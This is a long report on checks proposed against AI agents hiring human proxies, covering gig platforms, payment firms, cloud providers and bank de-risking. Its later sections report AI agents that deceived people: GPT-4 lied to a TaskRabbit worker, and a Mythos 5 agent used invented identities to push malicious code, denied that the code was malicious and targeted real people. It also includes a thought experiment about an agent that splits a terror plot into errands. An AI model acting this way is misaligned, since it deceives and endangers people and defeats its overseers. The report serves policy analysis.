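# Civil-liberties and financial-exclusion costs of checks aimed at AI proxies

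## AI proxies and the checks proposed against them

An AI proxy is a person who, knowingly or not, carries out a task for an AI system that is acting outside what its operator authorised. AI agents are programs built on language models that can plan and act with little supervision. They can send messages, fill in forms and make payments, but they have no body or legal identity, so they cannot sign for a parcel or open an ordinary bank account. The banking system developed around human account holders with a legal identity, a home address and documents that a bank can verify (FinTech Weekly, 2026). A person with these may be willing to use them on someone else's behalf for a fee.

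Researchers and policy analysts have proposed stricter checks where an AI system might find or use such help: gig platforms (websites where strangers hire one another for short jobs), payment firms, and cloud providers, which rent out computers over the internet. Most people subject to these checks would be ordinary workers and customers, and some would lose money, privacy or an account. The proposals therefore raise questions of civil liberties and financial exclusion (being unable to get or keep basic accounts and payment services).

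Suppose a company uses an agent to answer customers' emails. Through a flaw in its training or a misreading of its instructions, the agent starts looking for a computer that the company does not control. It posts a job on a gig platform, offering $40 to someone who will rent a server in their own name and send over the login. The agent is then the requester, the party that posts and pays for a task, and whoever takes the job is the worker and an AI proxy. A proxy might also be hired to collect a parcel or open an account. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, notes that an agent needs card details or a login from its user before it can hire anyone, but can then brief and pay workers by itself.

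### Who knows, and whose aim it is

Some helpers do not know whom they are working for. Krook imagines an agent that splits a terrorist attack into errands for different workers: buy fertiliser and a backpack, rent storage space, find out where a big match will take place, and buy tickets to it. Each errand is legal, and a worker who does only one cannot see the plan. English criminal law calls such a person an innocent agent. Krook cites an old case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple and she gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, but not his wife. A worker who knows of the crime can be guilty even though no court can try the AI system. Krook thinks a worker who suspects something and deliberately avoids asking may be guilty too.

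A check that warns workers that the requester is software may deter honest workers, but it will not deter those who already know and want the money.

Whose aim the task serves also matters. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) studied 303 jobs on RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people, and considered three kinds of wrongdoer. They found direct evidence of people using the site's software connections to automate fraud. They found only suggestive evidence of agents acting in ways their owners had not approved, and could not rule out that a human was in control. They saw no case of an agent hijacked by an outsider's hidden instructions. Fraudsters who hire helpers through agents are therefore a real threat, but the threat of an AI system hiring people to pursue an aim of its own is still speculative.

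Many cases fall between the two. In one of Krook's scenarios, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and returns to find that it has set up a pyramid scheme, with staff hired on the gig platform Fiverr. The user set the goal, but nobody authorised the scheme, so the people it hired count as AI proxies. Something similar, without the hired staff, happened in the summer of 2026, when AI models under test broke into the machine-learning company Hugging Face's systems and took data. Advisor Perspectives' *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026) stresses that the researchers had switched off the normal safeguards and that the models were trying to pass the test their owners had set. A few months earlier, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, had listed "recruiting human assistance" among the signs that an AI system is gathering resources without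 permission. They also wrote that there was hard evidence of malicious use by people, but not yet of AI systems' potential to escape human control. The break-in weakens the second claim for agents that overreach in pursuit of an assigned goal, but much less for agents with goals of their own.

### Three kinds of check

An identity check requires people to prove who they are before using a service. In finance, it is called "know your customer". American banks must form a "reasonable belief" that they know each customer's true identity, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper that suggests similar vetting for users of AI models with dangerous capabilities. Banks ask for government documents, and they may ask a company who ultimately owns it or search the news for signs of crime.

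Task screening means reviewing the content of a job, payment or computation for signs of harm. Monitoring means watching an account's activity over time and reporting what looks wrong. In finance, monitoring often leads to a suspicious activity report, which the firm must file with the authorities and may not disclose to the customer.

| | Identity check | Task screening | Monitoring with reports |
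|---|---|---|---|
| **Gig platform** | Workers show documents; a stricter version asks requesters for them too | The platform reads each job before publishing it. Falls on requesters, and on workers when a job disappears | The platform looks for accounts that post in rapid bursts. Falls on requesters |
| **Payment system** | Every account holder shows documents; an agent may need a credential of its own | The firm holds or refuses an odd payment. Falls on payer and payee | The firm watches all accounts and files reports. Falls on every customer |
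| **Cloud provider** | Every customer, or every large one, shows documents | The provider examines what the rented machines are doing. Falls on the customer who rented them | The provider keeps logs under each customer's name. Falls on every customer it covers |

Gig platforms tend to check the wrong party, the worker rather than the requester. Worker profiles on RentAHuman carry identity badges, but the field describing the requester was set to "human" for 300 of the 303 jobs, including all 99 that had arrived through software channels. Checking workers can help the police trace an errand afterwards, or keep out someone the platform has already banned. It cannot reveal an AI proxy, because the proxy is a real person with genuine identity documents. Banks and cloud providers face the same problem once the worker has opened the account or rented the server, because the worker is then their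 customer and they never see the requester. Only a check on requesters at the point of hiring directly addresses who wants the task done.

Requesters can borrow identities, though. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that user accounts and card payments already tie people to their identities, so anyone who wants to misuse an agent anonymously must first disguise who is behind the accounts. That is true, but the disguise may be cheap. Mehta and Deshkumar found jobs offering $12 to $15 for each new email account, with room for up to 100 workers, and one offering $150 for each verified account on a financial platform.

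Several proposals would put the check on the agent itself. *How to Count AIs* (2026), by Arbel, Salib and Goldstein, would require agents to show a credential whenever they do something economically significant, and businesses to verify it. A person shopping online would face no new check. The seller would learn that the agent's credential was valid but ordinarily not who was behind the agent, much as a shop accepts a card and leaves the cardholder's details with the bank. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of agents, and participating businesses would refuse to give computing power, money or data to unregistered ones. The register's protection would grow only as more businesses joined. Payment companies have started on their own versions. American Banker's *Banks need to be at the table* describes a Mastercard system that ties each agent to a cardholder and a Visa system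 that lets merchants verify an agent by cryptographic signature.

These checks work for agents that present themselves as agents. An agent acting without permission has every reason to pass for a person, so a business that wants to catch it must find a way to tell the two apart. The simplest way is to ask every customer for more proof. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* predicts that service providers may raise their authentication requirements for this reason. Payment firms in Britain and the European Union already have to authenticate electronic payments with at least two independent elements, drawn from something the payer knows, something the payer has and a physical trait. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, points out that an agent cannot type a PIN or offer a fingerprint in the usual way, so payment firms must decide how to let legitimate agents through.

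How many cloud customers a check would cover depends on how much computing power triggers it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud providers verify customers who rent more than a set amount, log their use by identity, and add monitoring and reporting. It focuses on training the most advanced models, which few customers do. In *Algorithms of Evasion*, Arnold (2026) wants cloud providers to identify anyone renting high-performance capacity "capable of running agentic AI networks". Running agents takes far less computing power than training a leading model, so that threshold would probably cover many more customers. Arnold is writing about sanctions evasion by North Korea and Iran, but a check on AI systems with aims of their own would look much the same.

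People can evade screening by splitting a task into smaller jobs, a problem banks know well. The Google DeepMind paper describes how some customers began to spread their money over several days or several banks when the law made banks report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Krook's example of the fertiliser and match tickets splits up errands in the same way. A platform that reads each job separately will find nothing wrong with any of them, and a platform that tries to connect them must keep and compare records of what all its users do.

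### What the checks can cost

These checks can deprive people of income, accounts and anonymity, expose their identity data, and penalize them without explanation or appeal. A worker whose documents fail a check cannot work until somebody corrects the problem. A customer whose payments look odd may lose the account, and a firm that fears a fine may refuse a whole category of customers, a practice called de-risking. In 2024, the US Treasury fined TD Bank $1.3 billion over failures in its customer checks.

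People lose their anonymity as soon as a service demands their name, even if nobody misuses it. The documents the service stores create a separate danger. Arnold, who favours stronger checks, warns that a breach of a biometric database, which holds faces, voices or behavioural patterns, could leave people more vulnerable to identity theft than before.

Banks penalize customers without explanation partly because they are not allowed to tell them about suspicious activity reports. Krook observes that when the user behind an agent has hidden their identity, the worker may be the only identifiable human involved, and the police may have a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible. Krook would nonetheless make workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and thinks courts may eventually require them to take reasonable care with agents' requests. Workers would then be responsible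 for part of the screening, although they know the least about what a task is for.

### Base rates and false alarms

The base rate is the share of examined cases that involve what a check is meant to find. If one gig job in ten thousand comes from an AI system acting without permission, the base rate is one in ten thousand.

A false alarm occurs when a check flags or blocks a legitimate person or task. When the base rate of illegitimate cases is very low, even an accurate check can raise more false alarms than true ones, because it screens so many more legitimate cases.

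Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that looked for things such as requests to create accounts or many places at a low price, and ran them over their 303 jobs. The rules flagged 52 jobs, of which the researchers counted 51 as abuse and one as a false alarm. That is one false alarm in 252 legitimate jobs, or 0.4%. If a platform had a million jobs, 100 of them from AI systems acting without permission, rules with the same error rate would flag about 4,000 legitimate jobs to find, at best, those 100.

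The true error rate is probably higher, because the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the same jobs they tested them on. The six classes of abuse they describe also add up to only 35 jobs, not 51. Their labels are debatable too. One job that both marked as relevant to security asked for someone to bring a man a cold soft drink at the door of a Barcelona club. Krook quotes what appears to be the same advertisement as an example of how unserious the site can be.

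The 17% of jobs counted as abuse covers fraud and misuse of every kind, and nobody knows the figure for AI proxies. Payment monitoring has a related problem because lawful use of agents is growing. American Banker's *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance* notes that an agent continuously moving its owner's money can confuse systems built to spot abnormal human behaviour. Arnold's proposed circuit breaker, which would freeze a chain of automated transfers that crossed, say, ten jurisdictions in ten seconds, could also stop legitimate transfers.

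### Reasoning from other checks

Almost no legislator or regulator has written a rule specifically against AI proxies. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, found no general protocol for recruiting, paying and verifying human workers across institutions. *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of agents that buy and sell, raises the question of who the "customer" is when an agent controls an account and transacts independently. The harm that checks against AI proxies would do must therefore be inferred from checks with other purposes: money-laundering rules and the account closures that accompany them, identity checks on gig workers, an American proposal to identify cloud customers, and the checks that AI companies began applying to their own users in 2026.

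The inference from banking could overstate or understate the costs of these checks. Banks refuse customers under the threat of very large fines, and a gig platform that faced no such threat might be more lenient. A credential that only agents had to show could spare most people altogether. On the other hand, Arnold reports that generative AI can mass-produce convincing driving licences and bank statements, so a platform trying to keep out an AI requester might have to demand stronger proof than banks do now. AI proxies may also be harder to detect than money launderers, who have to move suspicious money. If a proxy only collects a parcel, a check sensitive enough to flag it would also stop a great many other people collecting parcels.

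## What is known of AI systems using people

In March 2023 OpenAI described a test of GPT-4, then its newest language model. Outside researchers set up and supervised the test. To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out, the model messaged a worker on the gig platform TaskRabbit for help. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The test showed that the model could lie to a worker to complete a task, but not that it would seek out workers unprompted.

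Two records from 2026 are more informative. One is Mehta and Deshkumar's study of the jobs on RentAHuman, and the other describes an incident at a British government institute in which AI agents being tested tried to deceive real people.

### Who was hiring on RentAHuman

On 20 February 2026, about two weeks after RentAHuman launched, Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 jobs publicly listed on the site. Of these, 204 had come through the ordinary website and 99 through software. Of the 99, 47 came over the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to outside services, and 52 came with keys that let any program post.

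Those 99 jobs may not have come from AI systems acting alone. A person can write a short script that posts jobs, or approve each post an AI model makes. The researchers looked for signs of automation and found many. The median gap between jobs was four minutes in the software channels and 34 minutes on the website. One account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, under three names, including "Claude". Some jobs told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, which a person is unlikely to have typed. This is good evidence that programs posted the jobs, but it reveals little about who decided what to ask for. The count of 99 may also be too low, because a program that operates a web browser looks like an ordinary visitor.

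A few jobs come closer to the feared case. An account named after a coding assistant posted seven software and design jobs, and Mehta and Deshkumar think such an assistant could do this without the developer noticing. If that is what happened, anyone who took one of the jobs was an AI proxy, though a harmless one. Another account offered $90 for a robot shell design and explained, "I need a body." This seems at least as likely to be a person's joke as an agent's plan.

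Workers had no reliable way to tell who was hiring, because posters could change their display names at will and job descriptions covered only the immediate errand. RentAHuman did record the channel each job came through, and the researchers recommend that the site show this to workers, which would not require anyone to prove their identity.

### What the jobs asked for

The two researchers labelled every job independently, settled their disagreements by discussion, and sorted the abusive jobs into six classes.

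| Class of abuse | Jobs | Median pay per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Open email accounts in bulk |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attend job interviews and daily meetings as another engineer |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Photograph a glacier, with location data attached |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account, with 500 places on offer |
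| Getting round login codes | 1 | $60 | Help with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through the poster's link |

The study's abstract gives a median price of $25 per worker for these abuses, but that is the median for all the jobs, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars each. Most of the abuse was cheaper, with medians of $13 or less in four of the six classes, which hold 30 of the 35 jobs in the table.

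Some of the labels are applied loosely. Seven of the twelve reconnaissance jobs came from one automated service that paid people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. A criminal could use such a service to check on a target, but someone could also use it to compile a directory. Another reconnaissance job, to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them face to face, is harder to explain as harmless.

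The referral jobs are the most directly relevant to identity checks. They paid workers $3 to $5 to register with a cryptocurrency or financial platform and complete its identity check. The requester wants the check completed because they are buying a verified account.

This kind of abuse also predates AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar cite two studies from 2011 and 2012 that found about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary gig platform, involved work such as creating accounts, solving CAPTCHAs or manipulating social media. The share on RentAHuman was 17%. A platform that screened for such work would mostly catch jobs posted by people.

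### How much hiring took place

The 303 jobs had room for 12,049 workers, and workers had filled 295 places, about 2.4%. Nine jobs, mostly campaigns to gain social media followers, accounted for 194 of the filled places. One passage of the study gives the 295 as a share of the 303 jobs, which cannot be right, because 168 jobs were still open and requesters had cancelled another 50.

The median job drew 29 applications. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but was never accepted or paid. Of the 37 jobs that the site marked as completed, 35 listed no worker. The researchers suspect that requesters collect the work from applicants and then close the job without paying. Their one trial fits this explanation, but the result would have been the same if the requester had lost interest. An unpaid worker may also have nobody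 to pursue, because no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person (JURIST, *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, 2026).

The German newspaper *Die Zeit* reached a harsher verdict, according to Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a summary by a company that sells AI tools. The reporter, Eva Wolfangel, drew on findings by Christopher Helm, an independent researcher who found that anyone could download RentAHuman's internal data without a password. The data contained about 500,000 profiles, more than 400,000 of them duplicates, and every one showed zero bookings. Helm also contacted hundreds of users. Some had paid $10 a month for a "verification" that was supposed to make them more visible to AI agents, and none had received a job.

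Wolfangel also looked into the most widely cited example of an AI system hiring people through the site, a bot called Memeothy. Three people had said publicly that it hired them. All three told Wolfangel they had approached the bot themselves and arranged the deals through private messages on the social network X. When *Die Zeit* wrote to Memeothy through RentAHuman, the replies took more than a week, which suggests a person was writing them.

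The count of zero bookings seems to conflict with the 295 filled places. Requesters could either book a worker directly or post a job for workers to apply to, and the column that Helm read may have counted only direct bookings. Alternatively, the places marked as filled may never have led to finished work. Either way, very little paid work had been done through the site by early 2026.

The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents* gives similar evidence. It describes how Reece Rogers of *WIRED* offered himself for hire for two days and earned nothing. He first offered to work for $5 an hour, but no bot contacted him. He then began applying for jobs. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic, and sent him ten messages within 24 hours when he hesitated. The delivery was a publicity stunt for a start-up, so even this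 agent was serving a human aim.

In December 2026 RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 profiles, up from the 539,000 workers it reported in February. Its homepage does not list the number of completed jobs. Profiles are a poor measure of size because, if Helm counted the duplicates correctly, fewer than 100,000 of the February profiles were distinct. PointGuard AI's *RentAHuman Agentic Marketplace Leak Exposes 187K User Emails* reports that in March researchers found 187,714 users' email addresses exposed to the public, which gives another rough indication of the site's size. Identifiers from the site's payment processor were exposed as well. A rule requiring gig platforms to collect identity documents would also apply to sites like this one.

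### An AI system that hires workers for a crime

Krook takes the site RentAHuman as proof that AI agents' use of human workers is "no longer theoretical", but concedes that some users call it a scam. Krook compares an agent that recruits workers for a crime to the mastermind of a heist film. Krook considers agents that overstep a lawful goal and users who hide their identity, as well as a user who orders a crime from a team of agents, which then hire people and spread responsibility so widely that it is hard to assign to anyone. The workers in that last case are helping a human criminal, because the agents are doing what their user asked.

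All three are thought experiments. The nearest real case in Krook's paper involves Jaswant Singh Chail, a man with a mental illness who told a companion chatbot in December 2021 that he meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot called the plan "very wise" and assured him that he could do it. Chail was later arrested with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted. Chail brought the plan to the chatbot, which encouraged him but had no plan of its own and recruited nobody.

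Krook argues that an agent could go further than a chatbot in using people because it can pay them. This is plausible, but the agent would need a marketplace where people finish the jobs they take. Fiverr and Upwork, which Krook also mentions, are better suited to this than RentAHuman was in its first months. They are not in the only existing dataset because they were not built for AI requesters.

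### The seven screening rules

Mehta and Deshkumar's rules are simple searches for words and numbers. The rule for many places offered at a low price flagged 35 jobs, and the rule for payment or contact outside the site flagged 18. The other five flagged account creation (8 jobs), social media following (5), shared passwords (4), secrecy or impersonation (2) and login codes (1). Some jobs triggered several rules, and together the rules flagged 52 jobs, with one false alarm.

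The researchers labeled the jobs before writing the rules, and they present this order as a safeguard against circular reasoning. It kept the rules from influencing the original labels, but the labels could still influence the rules. The final labels were not fully protected either, because the researchers took a second look at two borderline jobs that the rules had caught and counted both as abuse. A fair test would use jobs that the researchers had never seen.

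A bigger problem is that 51 flags were counted as correct but only 35 jobs fall into the six classes, which leaves at least 16 jobs that fit no class the researchers describe. The rule for many places at low pay probably flagged most of these. The other six rules produced at most 38 flags between them, so at least 13 of the 51 jobs must have been flagged by that rule alone. Plenty of honest work also offers many places at low pay, including surveys and product tests. If all 16 unexplained jobs were legitimate, the rules stopped 17 of 268 legitimate jobs, or about 6%, rather than 1 of 252.

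Even on the researchers' own labels, the sample is too small to establish the false-alarm rate. One false alarm in 252 jobs is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 2%. The researchers also didn't count obvious spam and test posts as false alarms, which is reasonable for a platform that wants such posts removed anyway but lowers the reported rate. On a platform with millions of jobs, a rate of 2% or 6% instead of 0.4% would mean many more honest people losing work.

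Mehta and Deshkumar admit that a careful poster could evade the rules by rewording a request, keeping all contact on the site, or splitting a large job into small ones. A language model can do all of this very easily. The researchers also could not see private messages, so a requester who saved the incriminating part for one would have escaped both the rules and the labels.

The rules target fraud, and none of them tests whether the requester is an AI system or whether anyone authorised the task. In Krook's terrorism scenario, the job of buying a backpack would have a single place at an ordinary price and involve no account or password, so it would trigger none of the rules. The rules could have removed the crudest fraud, but jobs asking for 100 new accounts with shared passwords stayed up for as long as their posters wanted, and some problematic jobs carried the site's "certified" badge.

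### The incident at the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models before and after their release. In July 2026 it was running a cybersecurity exercise in which an agent had to find protected data inside a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, AISI counted a total of 19 unauthorised actions that agents took on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

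That agent was trying to get malicious code into a public open-source software project, where anyone may propose a change but one of the maintainers who look after the project must approve it. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several people, and used these false identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds, citing the institute's technical report, that when another user called the change malicious, the agent denied it and quietly substituted a new version, claiming to have fixed an innocent mistake. The maintainer refused the code.

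The agent also wrote to people directly to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. One member of the public became suspicious and opened the code only in an isolated environment made for such code. The agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

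If the maintainer had approved the change, they would have become an unpaid AI proxy without knowing it. The deception resembles GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker in 2023, but in that case the testers had directed the model to a worker, whereas nobody at AISI had asked for any contact with outsiders.

AISI cautions that it had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the models differed from those the public can use. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without leaving the exercise, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models trained to behave well. When it published the report, AISI could not say how far the agents believed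 that the people they targeted were real.

Later work has made that last caveat less reassuring. In its recorded reasoning, which iTnews quotes, the agent concluded that the code-sharing site GitHub was probably real, yet it seems to have decided that the developers there were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the exercise in simulation to see how the model made such judgements. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the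 model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

The incident is therefore evidence that an agent will try to use people whom nobody authorised it to involve, but it is much weaker evidence of how often this happens. AISI does not know how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, and the figure of 10 runs in 122 comes from one difficult exercise with the filters off. As in the Hugging Face break-in, the agent was pursuing the goal its testers had set. In a follow-up published in October, AISI (2026) nonetheless describes the episode as partly a failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably respect the limits it had been given. AISI thinks this matters beyond testing because people increasingly leave models unsupervised on long tasks.

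### Which check would have mattered

The checks proposed for gig platforms and payment firms would have had nothing to act on, because none of the four kinds of behaviour that AISI singles out as most significant involved hiring or paying anyone. An identity check on cloud customers would also have failed, because the agents were running in AISI's own research environment and the check would have correctly identified the customer as part of the British government. A credential for AI agents would not have helped either, because this agent was pretending to be several people.

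An identity check on new GitHub accounts might have made the false identities harder to create. It would also have applied to everyone who contributes to open-source software, including people who use a pseudonym for good reasons. The current proposals would not require checks on code-sharing sites.

Two other safeguards did work, and neither required any outsider to show identity documents. The maintainer, who had been asked to perform the task, screened it by examining the proposed change before accepting it. The institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving their own systems on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. This monitoring by the operator came late, since the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. AISI is now building monitoring that can block such actions as they happen, along with tighter limits on what its agents can reach online.

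AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. Gig workers would find it harder to be as vigilant, because a worker asked to collect a parcel usually has only the requester's description to go on, whereas a maintainer can read code and see what it does.

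## Remittance firms and charities that lost their banks

Banks had to look for rare wrongdoers among millions of ordinary customers long before anyone proposed looking for AI proxies. In the 2010s many banks stopped serving two groups they considered risky: remittance firms, which send migrants' earnings to relatives abroad, and charities working in poor or war-torn countries. This shows how a duty to check customers can lead banks to stop serving them, although researchers disagree about how much the duty contributed.

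### Why a bank drops a whole category

A remittance firm pays its customers' money into its own bank account and sends it abroad from there. The bank handles money from thousands of people it has never met, and has to judge whether the firm checks them properly. Anti-money-laundering rules allow banks to take such clients but require them to assess the risk and watch the account, and regulators penalise banks that do this badly.

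Suppose a bank has 100 small remittance firms as clients, each paying £20,000 a year in fees. Assessing each firm costs £12,000 a year, so the bank makes £8,000 per firm, or £800,000 in total. But in an average year, one of the 100 is found to have moved criminal money, and the penalty, legal work and compensation cost the bank £1 million. The bank therefore loses £200,000 a year on these clients. It could check harder, but if an extra £6,000 per firm only halved the risk, it would spend £600,000 to save £500,000. Closing all 100 accounts would end the loss, but 99 firms that did nothing wrong would lose their bank.

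With these numbers, the bank could break even by raising its fee to £22,000. But it does not know the true odds. If it feared one failure a year in every fifty firms, it would need £32,000 from each, which a small firm may be unable to pay. Barclays now passes on some of these costs. Its published terms for such clients set a minimum revenue, let those below it make up the difference in fees, and require clients to pay for a yearly independent review of their crime controls. Barclays may refuse to handle money going to or from countries it rates as high-risk, whatever the client pays.

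A bank that supervises a client poorly can end up paying far more than it earned from that client. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) investigated Barclays' supervision of Premier FX, a currency and remittance firm whose customers lost about £10.1 million when it collapsed in 2018. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022), Barclays had earned £1,197,677 from the firm over seven and a half years. It reviewed the firm nine times in that period, but staff copied much of the text, including errors, from one review to the next. The FCA started with a fine of £119,767, a tenth of the revenue, judged that too low to be a deterrent, and raised it to £1,119,767. It then reduced the fine to £783,800 because Barclays settled. Barclays also agreed to repay the customers' losses, which brought its total bill to about nine times what it had earned.

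The failure the FCA punished had hurt customers, including retirees who had lost the proceeds of selling their homes. But a bank deciding whether to keep its other remittance clients will also consider the size of the penalty. In 2025 the FCA fined Barclays another £42 million for poor handling of financial-crime risks (FCA, 2025).

A gig platform would face a similar choice if the law imposed heavy fines for publishing jobs from AI systems acting without permission. Because the platform earns only a commission on each job, it might find it cheaper to refuse all jobs posted through software, or all new requesters, than to check each one.

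### Barclays and Dahabshiil

Somalia had almost no formal banks in the early 2010s, and the two largest transfer companies, Western Union and MoneyGram, did not operate there. Somalis abroad relied on specialist firms with thousands of local agents to send money home. According to Oxfam's *Hanging by a Thread*, these remittances totaled about $1.3 billion a year, which was 25% to 45% of the Somali economy and more than the country received in aid and foreign investment combined. The charity Adeso estimated that 40% of Somalis relied on the money for daily needs such as food, medicine and school fees. Garowe Online's *Somalis panic as cash flow dries up after U.S. remittance lifeline cut* describes Hassan Hussein Bulale, an elderly blind man in Hargeisa whose only income was $50 a month from a relative in the United States.

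Dahabshiil was one of the largest of these firms and had banked with Barclays for more than 15 years. On 8 May 2013 Barclays announced that it would close the firm's accounts on 10 July. Dahabshiil says the bank did not consult it. Barclays also told some 250 other money transfer companies that it would close their accounts (Colchester 2014). It did not accuse Dahabshiil of a particular offence. In a response quoted in FinTech Futures' *Barclays loses High Court battle on remittance closures*, the bank said that criminals' transfers might pass through such firms and that regulators had fined other banks hundreds of millions for failures of this kind.

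The British government expected remittances to continue, because some larger firms were finding other banks and the rest could move cash. In a statement that Hiiraan Online reprinted, it also cited a National Crime Agency estimate that criminals laundered about £1.5 billion a year through British money-service businesses.

Dahabshiil sued Barclays under competition law, arguing that the bank dominated the supply of banking to remittance firms and was abusing that position. On 5 November 2013 Mr Justice Henderson ordered Barclays to keep the accounts open until a trial. According to Brick Court Chambers' *International money remitter wins interim injunction against Barclays* (2013), he thought it seriously arguable that Barclays was dominant, and that money paid later would not make up for closing the accounts now. He left it to the trial to decide whether Barclays had a good reason to close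 them. The two sides settled in April 2014, before the trial, giving Dahabshiil time to move elsewhere. No court therefore decided whether fear of money-laundering penalties justified dropping a firm that had not broken the rules.

### The American closures

Sunrise Community Bank in Minneapolis closed its accounts for Somali remittance firms on 30 December 2011, after it failed to get a government waiver protecting it from liability under anti-money-laundering rules. The World Bank's *Remittances at Risk* describes it as apparently the last bank in the city to serve them.

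The Atlantic Council estimated that up to 80% of American transfers to Somalia had passed through Merchants Bank of California, a small lender with $81 million in assets. In June 2014 its federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued an order against it, apparently because it had not properly monitored where the money was going. Merchants then told about ten Somali firms that it would close their accounts, reversed the decision, and went ahead on 6 February 2015. In a letter to clients, quoted in the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Carson Lender Had Big Role in Somalia Money*, the bank blamed "ever-changing regulatory requirements and expenses." Regulators said they had not ordered it to drop these clients. These statements can both be true, because an order to monitor clients better raises the cost of keeping them. The Center for Global Development's *And Then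 There Were None?* (2015) reported that Westpac, the last big Australian bank in the business, was due to begin closing remittance firms' accounts a few weeks after Merchants did.

Transfers to Somalia continued. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, later interviewed 12 money transmitters serving Somalia, Haiti, Liberia and Nepal. All 12 had lost some of their banks during the previous ten years, but money was still reaching these countries. In *Remittances to Fragile Countries* (2018), the GAO urged the US Treasury to assess the risks of a shift to channels outside the banks. Some firms were by then sending cash in suitcases. When flights stopped during the coronavirus pandemic, couriers could no longer carry cash to the Gulf, where firms often settled their accounts, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized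 Crime's *Stricter measures targeting remittance companies*.

The evidence on prices is poor. Somalia had been a fairly cheap destination. The Rift Valley Institute's *Challenges for the Somali money transfer sector* reports that sending £120 there from Britain cost 5.65% of the sum in the third quarter of 2013, against 7.36% for Nigeria and 9.77% for Kenya. After the American closures, Jibril Mohamed, who ran a Somali community organisation in Ohio, said the rate in Cleveland had doubled as firms disappeared, according to Hiiraan Online's *Money keeps moving toward Somalia, sometimes in suitcases*. The article adds that firms were closing branches in places such as Fargo and Kansas City because they had no American account through which to move the money. Mohamed's account of one city cannot establish a national price rise, and the Treasury itself said accurate figures were hard to obtain.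 The forecasts of a complete shutdown were wrong, but some senders paid more or lost their nearest branch.

### Surveys of remittance firms and banks

For its *Report on the G20 Survey on De-risking Activities in the Remittance Market* (2015), the World Bank asked remittance firms, banks and governments in the G20 countries about account closures. The share of remittance firms that had lost no accounts fell from 67% in 2010 to 42% in 2014. Of the 82 firms that replied, 23 had no access to a bank account. Seventeen of these kept operating by using other remittance firms, transporting cash or putting business through personal accounts, and the other six could not operate normally. Thirty-eight firms had been notified that a bank was about to close an account.

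These figures probably describe the trend better than its size. Only 16% of the remittance firms the World Bank invited took part. Those with a grievance had more reason to reply, but firms that had already gone out of business could not answer. Of the 3,000 banks contacted, 25 replied, and the World Bank concedes that their answers have no statistical weight.

Among respondents, 11 of 13 governments and 72 of 82 firms thought that the authorities supervised the remittance sector adequately, but only 13 of 25 banks did. Banks that had left the business said they would return if supervision improved and regulators spelled out what they expected. Seventy-eight percent of the firms reported no sanction or other enforcement action, and neither the firms nor the banks listed actual violations among the five main reasons for closures. This is what one would expect if banks were judging remittance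 firms as a group rather than individually.

Banks dropped other banks as well. A small bank that wants to send dollars abroad usually needs a correspondent, a larger bank that holds an account for it and makes the payments. The World Bank's *Withdrawal from Correspondent Banking* (2015) surveyed 110 banking authorities, 20 large international banks and 170 smaller ones. About half of the authorities, a slightly larger share of the smaller banks and three-quarters of the large banks reported a decline in these relationships. Most of the banks that lost a correspondent found another, sometimes at a much higher price. In a survey by the IFC (2017), the World Bank's private-sector arm, 27% of all banks and 35% of those in sub-Saharan Africa reported a decline.

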